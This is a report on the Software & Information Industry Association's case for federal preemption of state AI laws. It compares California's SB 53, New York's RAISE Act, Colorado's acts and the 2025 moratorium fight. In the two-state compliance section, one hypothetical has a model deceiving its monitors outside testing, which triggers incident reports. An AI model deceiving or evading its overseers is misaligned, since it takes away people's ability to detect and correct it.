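# The Software & Information Industry Association's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

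## SIIA, state AI laws and how federal preemption works

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a US trade association for software companies, publishers and other information businesses. Since 2023 it has argued that Congress should set national rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that preempt, or displace, state law. Dozens of states have passed AI laws, so it matters how many of them a federal statute would displace and what Congress would put in their place.

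SIIA began in 1984 as the Software Publishers Association, which campaigned against software piracy. It merged with the Information Industry Association, a group for information publishers, on January 1, 1999, and took its present name. Chris Mohr, its president and chief executive, joined in 2015, according to SIIA's staff page. Paul Lekas, the executive vice president for global public policy and government affairs, speaks for it on most AI questions.

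SIIA's members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, as well as the educational publishers Pearson, Cengage, McGraw Hill and Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, according to its newsletter for August and September 2025 (SIIA, 2025). *Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online* (Lekas, 2025) also lists academic publishers, legal research services and financial data firms. In *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, Mohr (2026) told a House subcommittee that SIIA is unusual among technology trade groups in having "both publishers and platforms", which will face any new law "as claimants and as defendants". He put the membership at more than 350 companies, compared with the more than 450 that SIIA claimed in 2023.

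SIIA's AI developers and publishers can have conflicting interests on copyright, but their interests are closer on preemption. Google and Meta train large AI models, so state laws on model development apply to them directly. A textbook publisher is more likely to build a product on another company's model and sell it to schools in many states, where laws on the use of AI in education may apply. Both benefit from having one rule instead of several, provided it is no stricter than those it replaces. SIIA is therefore an interested party when it describes what state laws cost. However, it does not necessarily speak only for its biggest members. Microsoft quit in 2000 after the association sided against it in the federal antitrust case.

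### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause (Article VI, Clause 2), a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also state in a law that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services", according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of earlier technologies.

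The reach of express preemption depends almost entirely on the clause's wording, and a bill can include such a clause and still leave most state law in force. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the Senate in 2026, would give people a federal right over digital imitations of their voice and likeness. Its preemption clause covers only imitations "in an expressive work", and it spares state law that already existed on January 2, 2025. Mohr objected that Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which makes distributors of certain voice-cloning tools liable, would remain in force alongside the new federal right.

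Preemption can also be implied. Even without an express clause, a court may infer that federal law displaces a state law because a company cannot obey both, because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or because federal regulation of the field is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Each of these inferences requires a substantial federal law. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so industry groups ask for an express clause rather than leave the matter to the courts.

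A federal rule can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor. Congress chose a ceiling for nutrition labels on food, where, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, it wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. In 1967 it also set a ceiling for car emissions, overriding state rules but allowing California, which had acted first, to seek a waiver. Industry had found that it could accept two standards but not more.

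A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and it need not include federal rules to replace them. Congress debated a moratorium in 2025 that would have lasted ten years in its original form. Fu and Phillips-Robins think much of the argument over it was confused because people debated preemption in the abstract, when Congress has typically displaced state law by replacing it with a substantive federal rule. On their account, legislators also find out which state powers need to go by drafting that rule, whereas a moratorium blocks state laws first.

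The moratorium also raised a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that "regulates the conduct of [the] private actors" in it. State law gives way when Congress regulates companies, but Congress cannot merely order state legislatures to stop. The moratorium's breadth was another problem. LawAI, a legal research group, compared the moratorium with the 1978 airline statute and pointed out that the statute left the vast majority of state laws about airplanes alone. The moratorium would have reached almost any state law regulating AI models or systems, with a few exceptions. One was for laws of general applicability, such as consumer protection or discrimination laws that apply whether or not AI is involved.

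### The state laws in the debate

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, governs companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which the act defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives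 public bodies the means to check it. The act also protects whistleblowers, though Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. SIIA opposed the bill and wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto it, but he signed it. The act, the first state law of its kind, took effect on January 1, 2026.

California has since taken further action on AI. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, according to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

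New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from SB 53 than its final version does. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. It applied to models above the same computing threshold that had also cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Penalties ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. She complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

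The amended act, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, adopts California's thresholds and much of its language. It also lowers penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how the two laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Large, privately held developers must disclose who owns 5% or more of the company. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules and can accept compliance with a federal standard in place of some of New York's reporting duties. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

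Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was concerned less with catastrophe than with discrimination. It covered AI systems that companies use to make "consequential" decisions about people, in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education. Both the companies that build these systems and those that use them had duties under the act, which included assessing the systems for bias and taking reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. The act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27 of that year. The state's attorney general also said he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

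Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, after the House passed it 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1. The act mostly concerns notice and appeal. From January 1, 2027, developers must give their customers technical documentation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Those customers must tell consumers when a system is used, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review on request. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must give companies 60 days to cure a violation where a cure is possible. The act is narrower than the old law but still substantial. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it has no exemption for small organizations and covers tools that merely "assist" a decision, so long as they materially influence it. Business groups were still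 pressing the attorney general to revise his draft rules in the autumn of 2026, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. No company ever had to perform the duties in the 2024 act, which is still relevant when that act is cited as a burden on industry.

Illinois has since become the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law on frontier models. The law requires independent audits of certain large developers, as Jones (2026) notes in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group.

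Counts of state AI activity vary widely depending on what they include, and bills need to be distinguished from laws. The usual industry figure for bills introduced comes from a third trade group, ACT | The App Association (2025), which said in May 2025 that it was tracking more than 900. CCIA gave no total for 2026 but found that nearly every state with a legislative session that year had introduced AI legislation. Far fewer bills pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a New York University count of 107 laws relating directly to AI, enacted by 41 states in 2024. Just Security gives a more recent figure of nearly 100 measures across 38 states.

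Even the number of laws enacted overstates how much states regulate AI. Among the states that legislated in 2024, 22 banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 dealt with AI in political advertising. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, 15 created programs to fund research, and only Colorado put extensive duties on developers.

### What SIIA asked for before the moratorium

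SIIA's position predates all of these laws. Its *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI* (July 2023) states that "Federal law must preempt state law on AI oversight." SIIA cited consumer privacy as the reason. Congress had never passed a comprehensive privacy law, and SIIA said the resulting patchwork, the industry's word for differing state laws that apply to the same company or product, had raised compliance costs and confused consumers. A summary on SIIA's website words the same request more softly, with federal law taking "precedence over state law".

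The blueprint paired preemption with fairly light federal regulation, so it proposed a replacement framework rather than a moratorium. Congress would define high-risk AI systems, and existing agencies would then set requirements for their own sectors, such as housing, health and employment, with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). SIIA wanted no new regulator and saw "no need for additional enforcement authorities", because civil rights and consumer law already applied to AI. For general-purpose systems, it called regulation at the development stage "a fool's errand" and preferred restrictions on particular harmful uses. SIIA did not say in the blueprint which state laws would survive. Read literally, the sentence on preemption would displace state oversight even where federal agencies had chosen to require very little.

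Fifteen months later, SIIA made the request less directly. On October 29, 2024, Mohr wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate about bills they might pass before the 118th Congress ended. SIIA's letter, *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), backed two bills to authorize a federal body for AI safety, with a focus on frontier models. One reason was to "preempt state legislation" that might otherwise bring "onerous regulations and liability risk".

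The verb there probably has its everyday meaning of heading something off. The body Mohr described would work with developers and coordinate advice on national security. Creating it would not void any state statute, and he did not ask for a clause that would. He was betting that states would feel less need to legislate if Congress acted. He named California as the state most likely to legislate if Congress did nothing. A month earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter frontier bill than SB 53, which became law the following year. The executive branch had already set up such a body within NIST, the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

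The third document is Lekas's statement on the final report of the House's bipartisan AI task force, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. Speaking for SIIA, he welcomed the task force's recognition of "the need for a consolidated federal framework" and warned that "a patchwork of 50 different AI regulations" would create needless barriers to innovation. He also endorsed an incremental, sector-by-sector approach. Replacing state-by-state rules with a consolidated framework seems to require some preemption, but the statement does not include the word "preempt," and Lekas did not specify which state laws should be preempted or whether states could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

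SIIA's vocabulary changed across the three documents, but in all of them Congress legislates on AI first and state law gives way to what it has enacted. None of them proposes stopping the states first and writing the federal rules afterwards. The change in vocabulary does not show a retreat, because Mohr's letter referred Congress back to the blueprint and said that many of the bills he favored matched its recommendations. A letter about pending bills is also not the natural place to restate a whole program.

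## SIIA's argument that state AI laws form a patchwork

SIIA argued against state regulation of AI in two documents in September and October 2025. The first was its comments to the Justice Department, which had asked the public to identify state laws that harm the national economy or interstate commerce. The second was an essay that Lekas published shortly after Newsom signed SB 53. SIIA described the essay in its October newsletter as a call for Congress to respond to that law with a national framework for frontier models.

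Lekas argues that companies build AI models to sell across the country, while a state cannot regulate beyond its own borders. Every state that wants oversight therefore needs its own law and an office to run it, so even identical laws would leave a company reporting to many regulators and answering to many enforcers. Lekas expects the compliance costs to reach small developers later. He adds that states lack the expertise to judge national security risks, and that each state office storing technical data is another target for attackers. He also thinks that laws on "catastrophic risk" give a false sense of security.

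This argument is better than the usual one, which counts bills, because it works even if no two state laws contradict each other. Neil Bradley of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for example, wrote that more than a thousand AI-related bills in a year were "threatening a conflicting patchwork". But most bills fail, and even a count of enacted laws would show little about conflict, since a law on deepfakes in political advertising and a law on frontier models seldom impose duties on the same company for the same conduct. Finding a conflict requires comparing a single company's duties under each law.

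### State borders and the interstate market

Few people would dispute that companies build models for a national market. The claim about borders is weaker, and it can mean two things. As a constitutional claim, it would mean that a state may not impose rules whose costs fall mostly on businesses elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that idea in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, even if they were raised in other states, which supply nearly all the pork Californians eat. The producers argued that a state law is void if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. None of the nine justices accepted this as a general rule for laws that treat local and outside sellers alike. Six justices would keep a separate test, from the 1970 *Pike* case, in which a court weighs a law's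 burden on interstate commerce against its local benefit, but the producers still lost.

*Ross* does not settle the matter for AI. It concerned goods sold in California, and the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. New York's RAISE Act avoids that problem because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such clause. Morrison Foerster thinks it may therefore reach beyond California, while Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. A frontier developer with no staff, servers or customers in California would have a reasonable case against SB 53, but there may be no such developer.

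Lekas infers that states will duplicate one another's laws because each law's reach stops at the state border. In practice, this holds for SB 53's reporting and enforcement provisions, but much less for its publication requirement. Ohio would not receive a company's incident reports, and its attorney general could not sue if the company broke its promises. But people in Ohio can read a safety framework on the company's website as easily as people in California can.

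The Department of Justice made nearly the opposite complaint when it asked for comments. Quoting an executive order on energy, it objected to states "projecting the regulatory preferences of a few States into all States". If California's rules bind the whole industry in practice, other states have less reason to write their own, and the number of duplicate filings Lekas describes should stay small.

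Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accepts that AI crosses state lines and affects national security, but argues that these are reasons why Congress can or should regulate it, "not reasons why states cannot". This is a sound reply to the claim that state AI laws are already invalid. It is a weaker reply to Lekas, who was asking Congress to use the power that the article concedes it has.

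The Justice Department also received a letter opposing SIIA's position from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), signed by 33 current and former state legislators, from states as different as Vermont and Idaho, and by 13 civil society groups. They called state policymaking "the backbone of federalism" and quoted Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that a state can try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". That last phrase is the main point of dispute with SIIA, because if a developer has to change a model for everyone to satisfy one state, the experiment also affects the other states. The letter discusses federalism in general and does not address this problem. It also cites the courts' presumption against preemption, which would not help the states if Congress passed the express preemption clause that SIIA wants.

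The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, answers the legislators more directly in *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance*. It points out that federalism divides responsibilities among governments and is not another name for "states' rights". That is correct, but it doesn't settle which government should have which responsibilities. Events since then have given EPIC some support. New York dropped an annual audit when it rewrote its act to follow California's, so states sometimes learn from one another, though Illinois then took the opposite approach to audits.

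### One developer under two state laws

From January 1, 2027, a privately held company that offers its model in both California and New York must obey both SB 53 and the RAISE Act if it is above the computing and revenue thresholds the two acts share. The table compares the company's main duties under each act. It uses the statutory texts in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, with details from Cooley and Morrison Foerster.

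| Duty | California | New York | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, review it yearly, explain material changes within 30 days | Same, but described "in detail" | One document can serve both |
| Report on each new model | Publish by the time of release | Same | One document can serve both |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | Filed twice |
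| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Filed twice, with different deadlines |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same | One report may serve both |
| Ownership statement and fee | None | Renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs | New York only |
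| Frontier whistleblower rules | No retaliation; an anonymous internal channel | None | California only |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Both states can sue |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, the company's staff find good evidence that the model has deceived its monitors outside of testing, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company must report to New York by 9 a.m. on March 4 and to California by March 16. Both states require the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can send one report to both offices on March 4 and amend it as it learns more. New York's deadline gives it twelve fewer days than California's to improve the first report. If it reports to neither state, it risks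 a penalty of up to $1 million in each, a combined maximum of 0.4% of the lowest revenue at which it would count as a large developer.

Neither Cooley nor Morrison Foerster identifies a duty under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act that the other law forbids. Cooley concludes that a single compliance program for both is feasible. The law firm Wiley was less optimistic, calling the RAISE Act "another unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The laws could also diverge further because California has no equivalent of New York's rulemaking power. California's technology department can only recommend changes to definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

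Lekas is right that laws with nearly the same wording still create duplicate work. The duplication is modest with two states. If all fifty passed the same law, the company would send out 50 copies of every incident report and 200 risk summaries a year, and 50 attorneys general could each decide whether the company had followed its own framework. This is still a forecast, since only three states have passed such laws so far.

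Preemption is one way to avoid that outcome, but a milder one is for states to accept incident reports filed with each other. California and New York can already accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of their own incident reporting, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither accepts a report filed with another state. If both did, most of the double reporting would disappear without any action by Congress. California's legislators clearly see some value in uniformity, since SB 53 set a statewide rule and, according to a committee analysis, was amended to preempt local rules on frontier models.

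### What compliance costs

There is little evidence on the total cost. The Justice Department's request relied on "anecdotal evidence" of the burden of state laws. According to SIIA's summary of its comments, it replied that fragmented laws on privacy, AI and content moderation bring significant compliance costs. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Huddleston (2025) grouped the same subjects together in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*. Treating them as one problem makes it easy to apply a cost estimate from one field to another.

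The best-known estimate behind claims that the patchwork costs businesses billions is for privacy laws, not AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *KOSA Markup Letter*, written about a bill on children's online safety, repeats a projection that fifty state privacy laws could cost the economy $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. The projection comes from a 2022 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and assumes far more privacy laws than states had passed. One cannot simply scale it down for AI, because a privacy law can apply to any retailer with enough customers, while frontier AI laws apply to a handful of developers.

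Crenshaw, also of the U.S. Chamber, does make the claim about AI, warning of "crushing compliance costs" for small businesses and naming Colorado, California and New York as the sources of sweeping proposals. Colorado's original act can only have cost companies what they spent preparing for it. The App Association (2025), which represents small technology companies and supports preemption, acknowledges that the full financial impact of differing state AI rules "remains unclear".

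Privacy laws also feature heavily in EPIC's (2025) account of SIIA's comments to the Justice Department. EPIC reported that SIIA asked the department to use "all available tools" against state regulation and specifically targeted Maryland's data privacy act, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code and New York's Child Data Protection Act. EPIC is an opponent and may have picked the examples that suited it, but none of the three is mainly an AI law, so they are weak evidence for a patchwork of rules on frontier models.

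### Small developers

Lekas's claim about small developers is hard to reconcile with SB 53, the law he was writing about. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, and any company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations has large resources even if its revenue is low.

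He makes the claim as a prediction, and it is more plausible that way. California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but also that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover more developers unless someone raises it. The act requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year to keep the definitions at the frontier, but legislators would have to adopt them. Smaller firms might also come under these laws by modifying someone else's frontier model. Both states count the computing used for fine-tuning, and Cooley advises companies that modify such models to check whether they have become developers themselves.

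Small businesses have more reason to worry about laws on the use of AI. In an S&P Global article, Morgan Stevens of The App Association warned of "mountains of fees" if every state copied Colorado's 2024 act. But that act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments. Its replacement has no such exemption, so it is a better example for SIIA than SB 53.

### Expertise, stored data and false security

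Lekas has a good point about national security. The catastrophic risks in both acts include expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, and federal agencies have classified knowledge about such weapons that a state emergency office lacks. But SB 53 requires fairly little of that office, because developers design their own safety practices. Checking whether a company published what it had to, told the truth and followed its own framework is closer to ordinary law enforcement than to weapons science.

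Expertise matters more once something has gone wrong. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, said the law would strengthen the state's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to" critical incidents, but evaluating them requires people with expertise. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, which would help if federal officials acted on them. New York's regulator has experience with reports of cyber incidents, but that experience will not help it much with biological ones.

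The worry about attackers is also reasonable, but how serious it is depends on what the states store. Neither act requires a developer to hand over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers may redact sensitive details from what they publish and keep the unredacted versions themselves. The states receive incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and both acts exempt these from public records requests. A summary of how a model got around its developer's controls could still be valuable to a hostile government, and each additional office holding a copy adds some risk. New York's requirement for copies of federal reports adds slightly to that risk. A single federal archive would give attackers fewer targets, but a successful attacker would find everything in one place.

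The laws' definitions support the charge of false security. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and New York copied the wording. Neither incident rule would require a developer to report the theft of one of the world's most capable models if nobody had yet been hurt. The same California Legislature analysis shows that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

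The acts do more than this gap suggests. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, loss of control and the dangers of internal use, and the developer must follow it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, described it in a California State Senate press release as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". A legal requirement gives less careful companies a reason to match the others. If the law is too weak to justify the public's confidence, the natural remedy is a stronger state or federal law. SIIA opposed the stronger versions in both states.

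### SIIA's own record in the states

SIIA's objections to those bills went beyond the number of regulators. In their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), sent to Newsom on August 30, 2024, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association argued that the bill would undermine innovation, hurt California's economy and weaken national security. In a separate statement on the bill, SIIA welcomed some amendments but warned that state action "could fragment the AI landscape".

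SIIA then joined a letter against New York's bill (reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*), and in July 2025 it asked Hochul to veto the bill. According to SIIA's newsletter, it warned her that the bill's broad requirements might drive AI development out of New York. This warning fits oddly with the argument about an interstate market. Under the final act, at least, a developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it kept offering its model in New York.

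SIIA asked for a veto of SB 53 after working on the bill with the California Chamber of Commerce throughout the session and publicly opposing it in September 2025. A month later Lekas called the new law a vast improvement on SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, a 72-hour reporting deadline, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. SIIA could consistently prefer the milder bill and still want neither. But Lekas's praise shows that SIIA cares a good deal about what a state law requires, while his argument from duplication would apply equally to a mild law and a harsh one.

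California's chatbot bills show this more clearly. SIIA asked Newsom to veto AB 1064, saying it defined "companion chatbots" so broadly that it could restrict useful tools in education. When he signed a different bill, SB 243, SIIA applauded his "thoughtful approach" and said the law created safeguards without stifling innovation. Companies sell companion chatbots nationwide, as they do frontier models, and another state could copy SB 243 and add its own reporting requirements and enforcers. SIIA's 2023 blueprint made no exception for laws about consumer products, though SIIA might argue that they are a more natural subject for states than laws about how companies train models.

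## The 2025 moratorium proposal and its removal by the Senate

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures. They were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. An ordinary bill would have needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other policy, which is why the ban later became a condition on broadband grants.

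### The House text

Section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing, though not from passing, any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The broad definition of an automated decision system included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A formula for rating insurance applicants could therefore qualify even if it contained nothing most people would call AI.

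The section exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and procurement. It also exempted requirements in generally applicable laws if they treated AI the same as other systems that do comparable work. A state could therefore have enforced a privacy rule against a chatbot if the rule covered all customer-service software, but not if it covered only chatbots. However, the committee carelessly joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, the section let states enforce a law only if it both promoted AI and treated it neutrally. The committee almost certainly did not intend this, but a company fighting a state lawsuit could have argued for that reading.

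The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, after two late changes described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final House wording, in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce" and let states enforce any provision that carries a criminal penalty. The first change narrowed the ban very little, since companies sell most AI products across state lines. The second mattered more because a state could still prosecute people for AI-generated child abuse images if its law made such images a crime. Colorado's 2024 act relied on civil enforcement and would have become unenforceable, as would the frontier AI laws that California and New York adopted later.

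The same section tied the ban to the budget by giving the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI. Representative Obernolte argued that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" this spending. The connection was weak, because a state rule on hiring software, for example, would do little to stop a federal department from buying AI. Inside Global Tech warned that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether a provision meets the Byrd Rule, might reject the moratorium.

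### The Senate text and the broadband money

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a different version on June 5. Axios (2025) noted that the House had imposed its ban without conditions, while Cruz would withhold money from states that wanted to regulate AI. His text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to build internet networks, and allowed states to spend it on AI infrastructure. A state that took a share had to suspend enforcement of its AI laws for ten years. Making this a condition of a federal grant tied the provision much more closely to spending, and the parliamentarian concluded that it complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Inside Privacy, another Covington blog.

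Cruz insisted that the pause was voluntary. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary of a revised text, he said the conditions applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take some of the new money. He also set aside $25 million of the $500 million for negotiating bulk-purchase contracts, which left $475 million, or $9.5 million per state if all fifty shared it equally. California could have turned down that amount and kept its laws, so a truly voluntary pause would have left the patchwork of state laws in place wherever legislators cared most about regulating AI.

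Opponents thought the pause was much less voluntary than Cruz claimed, because the government had already committed $42.45 billion to the states through BEAD. The day after he published his text, Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that it would let the Commerce Department take that money back. In *The AI Moratorium*, a LawAI commentary, Bullock and Arnold (2025) explained that one subsection applied the pause only to money granted after the bill became law, but another allowed the department to withdraw "grant funds" from any state that broke the conditions, without limiting this to the new funds. A state that accepted a small share of the $500 million and later violated the pause, even by accident, could lose its whole broadband allocation. Refusing the new money was safer, but if the department withdrew a state's existing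 grant for poor performance, the pause would apply when the money was granted again.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought that even refusing the new money would not protect a state. States had received their allocations but had not yet committed the money to the companies that would build the networks. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell interpreted the proposal as barring them from doing so until they certified that they would pause their AI laws. Utah, which requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI, would have had $317 million frozen.

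A revised text later reduced this danger. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had criticized the provision, acknowledged that the revision addressed nearly all of its concerns about existing BEAD money, though one ambiguous phrase remained. It also cited a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, saying that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". The think tank observed that this suggested he did not regard the pause as optional. Cruz's two aims conflicted, because the provision could end the patchwork only if states could not afford to refuse, and the more it threatened their existing grants, the less voluntary it was.

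### SIIA's statement and the other trade groups

In a June 9, 2025 statement on the Senate text, SIIA supported national, uniform rules for AI and called nearly 1,000 state bills "an impossible situation". It described the Senate text as a "first step" and asked that broadband money reach the states quickly, but did not endorse the ten-year term.

The Senate text would have suspended some state rules, but it contained no rules for AI companies, so it could not by itself produce the uniform rules SIIA wanted. SIIA had previously wanted Congress to legislate first. By calling the pause a "first step," SIIA accepted that it would come before federal rules, at least for this bill, though those rules were still its goal.

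The request about broadband is harder to reconcile with the bill. By Cruz's account, there was no conflict because existing grants would go out as before, but by Cantwell's, the conditions would have delayed the money SIIA wanted to speed up. SIIA had worked on internet access before. Its *Monthly Policy Newsletter* (2025) for June celebrates a Supreme Court decision upholding the federal fund that subsidizes connections for schools and libraries, a case in which SIIA had filed a brief. The same newsletter describes the June 9 statement as "expressing our support for national, uniform rules for AI governance", but not as support for the moratorium.

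Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee included SIIA among the 41 entries in its *List of Supporting Organizations*, along with Google, Meta and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The list gives no evidence for any entry. The committee's press release *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which links to the list, quotes eleven supporters, but not SIIA. SIIA can fairly be said to have given the Senate text qualified support, but its own words do not go as far as supporting a ten-year ban.

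The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and its co-signatories were more direct. In a letter to Senate leaders, also dated June 9, they wrote that they "strongly support the proposed 10-year moratorium". They argued that even states without AI laws would suffer, because companies would design one national product to satisfy the states that had them. SIIA did not sign, but this is weak evidence of its position, because no national technology association did. The other five national signatories represented career colleges, oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment.

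The Consumer Technology Association (2025), SIIA's partner in opposing California's SB 1047, urged the Senate on June 24 to "preserve the 10-year moratorium". It argued that states could still act against deception, discrimination and safety risks as long as they did not single out AI. The Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software to other businesses, was more guarded. Its *BSA Statement on Proposed 'Pause' on State AI Laws* (2025) describes the pause as an attempt to address "a worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable laws, and backs national standards without expressly endorsing the pause. Cruz's committee left the alliance off its list. SIIA was slightly more supportive than the alliance, calling the Senate text a "first step", but much less supportive than the Chamber.

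### No federal protection in return

The opposition included many Republicans. Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* counted 260 state lawmakers and 40 attorneys general against the provision, and Inside Privacy noted that the lawmakers came from all fifty states. In a letter quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee document, seventeen Republican governors, including those of Arkansas, Georgia and Utah, refused to support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

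While the governors were defending the states' right to regulate, child-safety groups feared that nobody would regulate AI at all. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group, helped lead more than 140 organizations in a letter warning that the ban would wipe out state laws "without putting new federal protections in place". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, wrote that companies would be able to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

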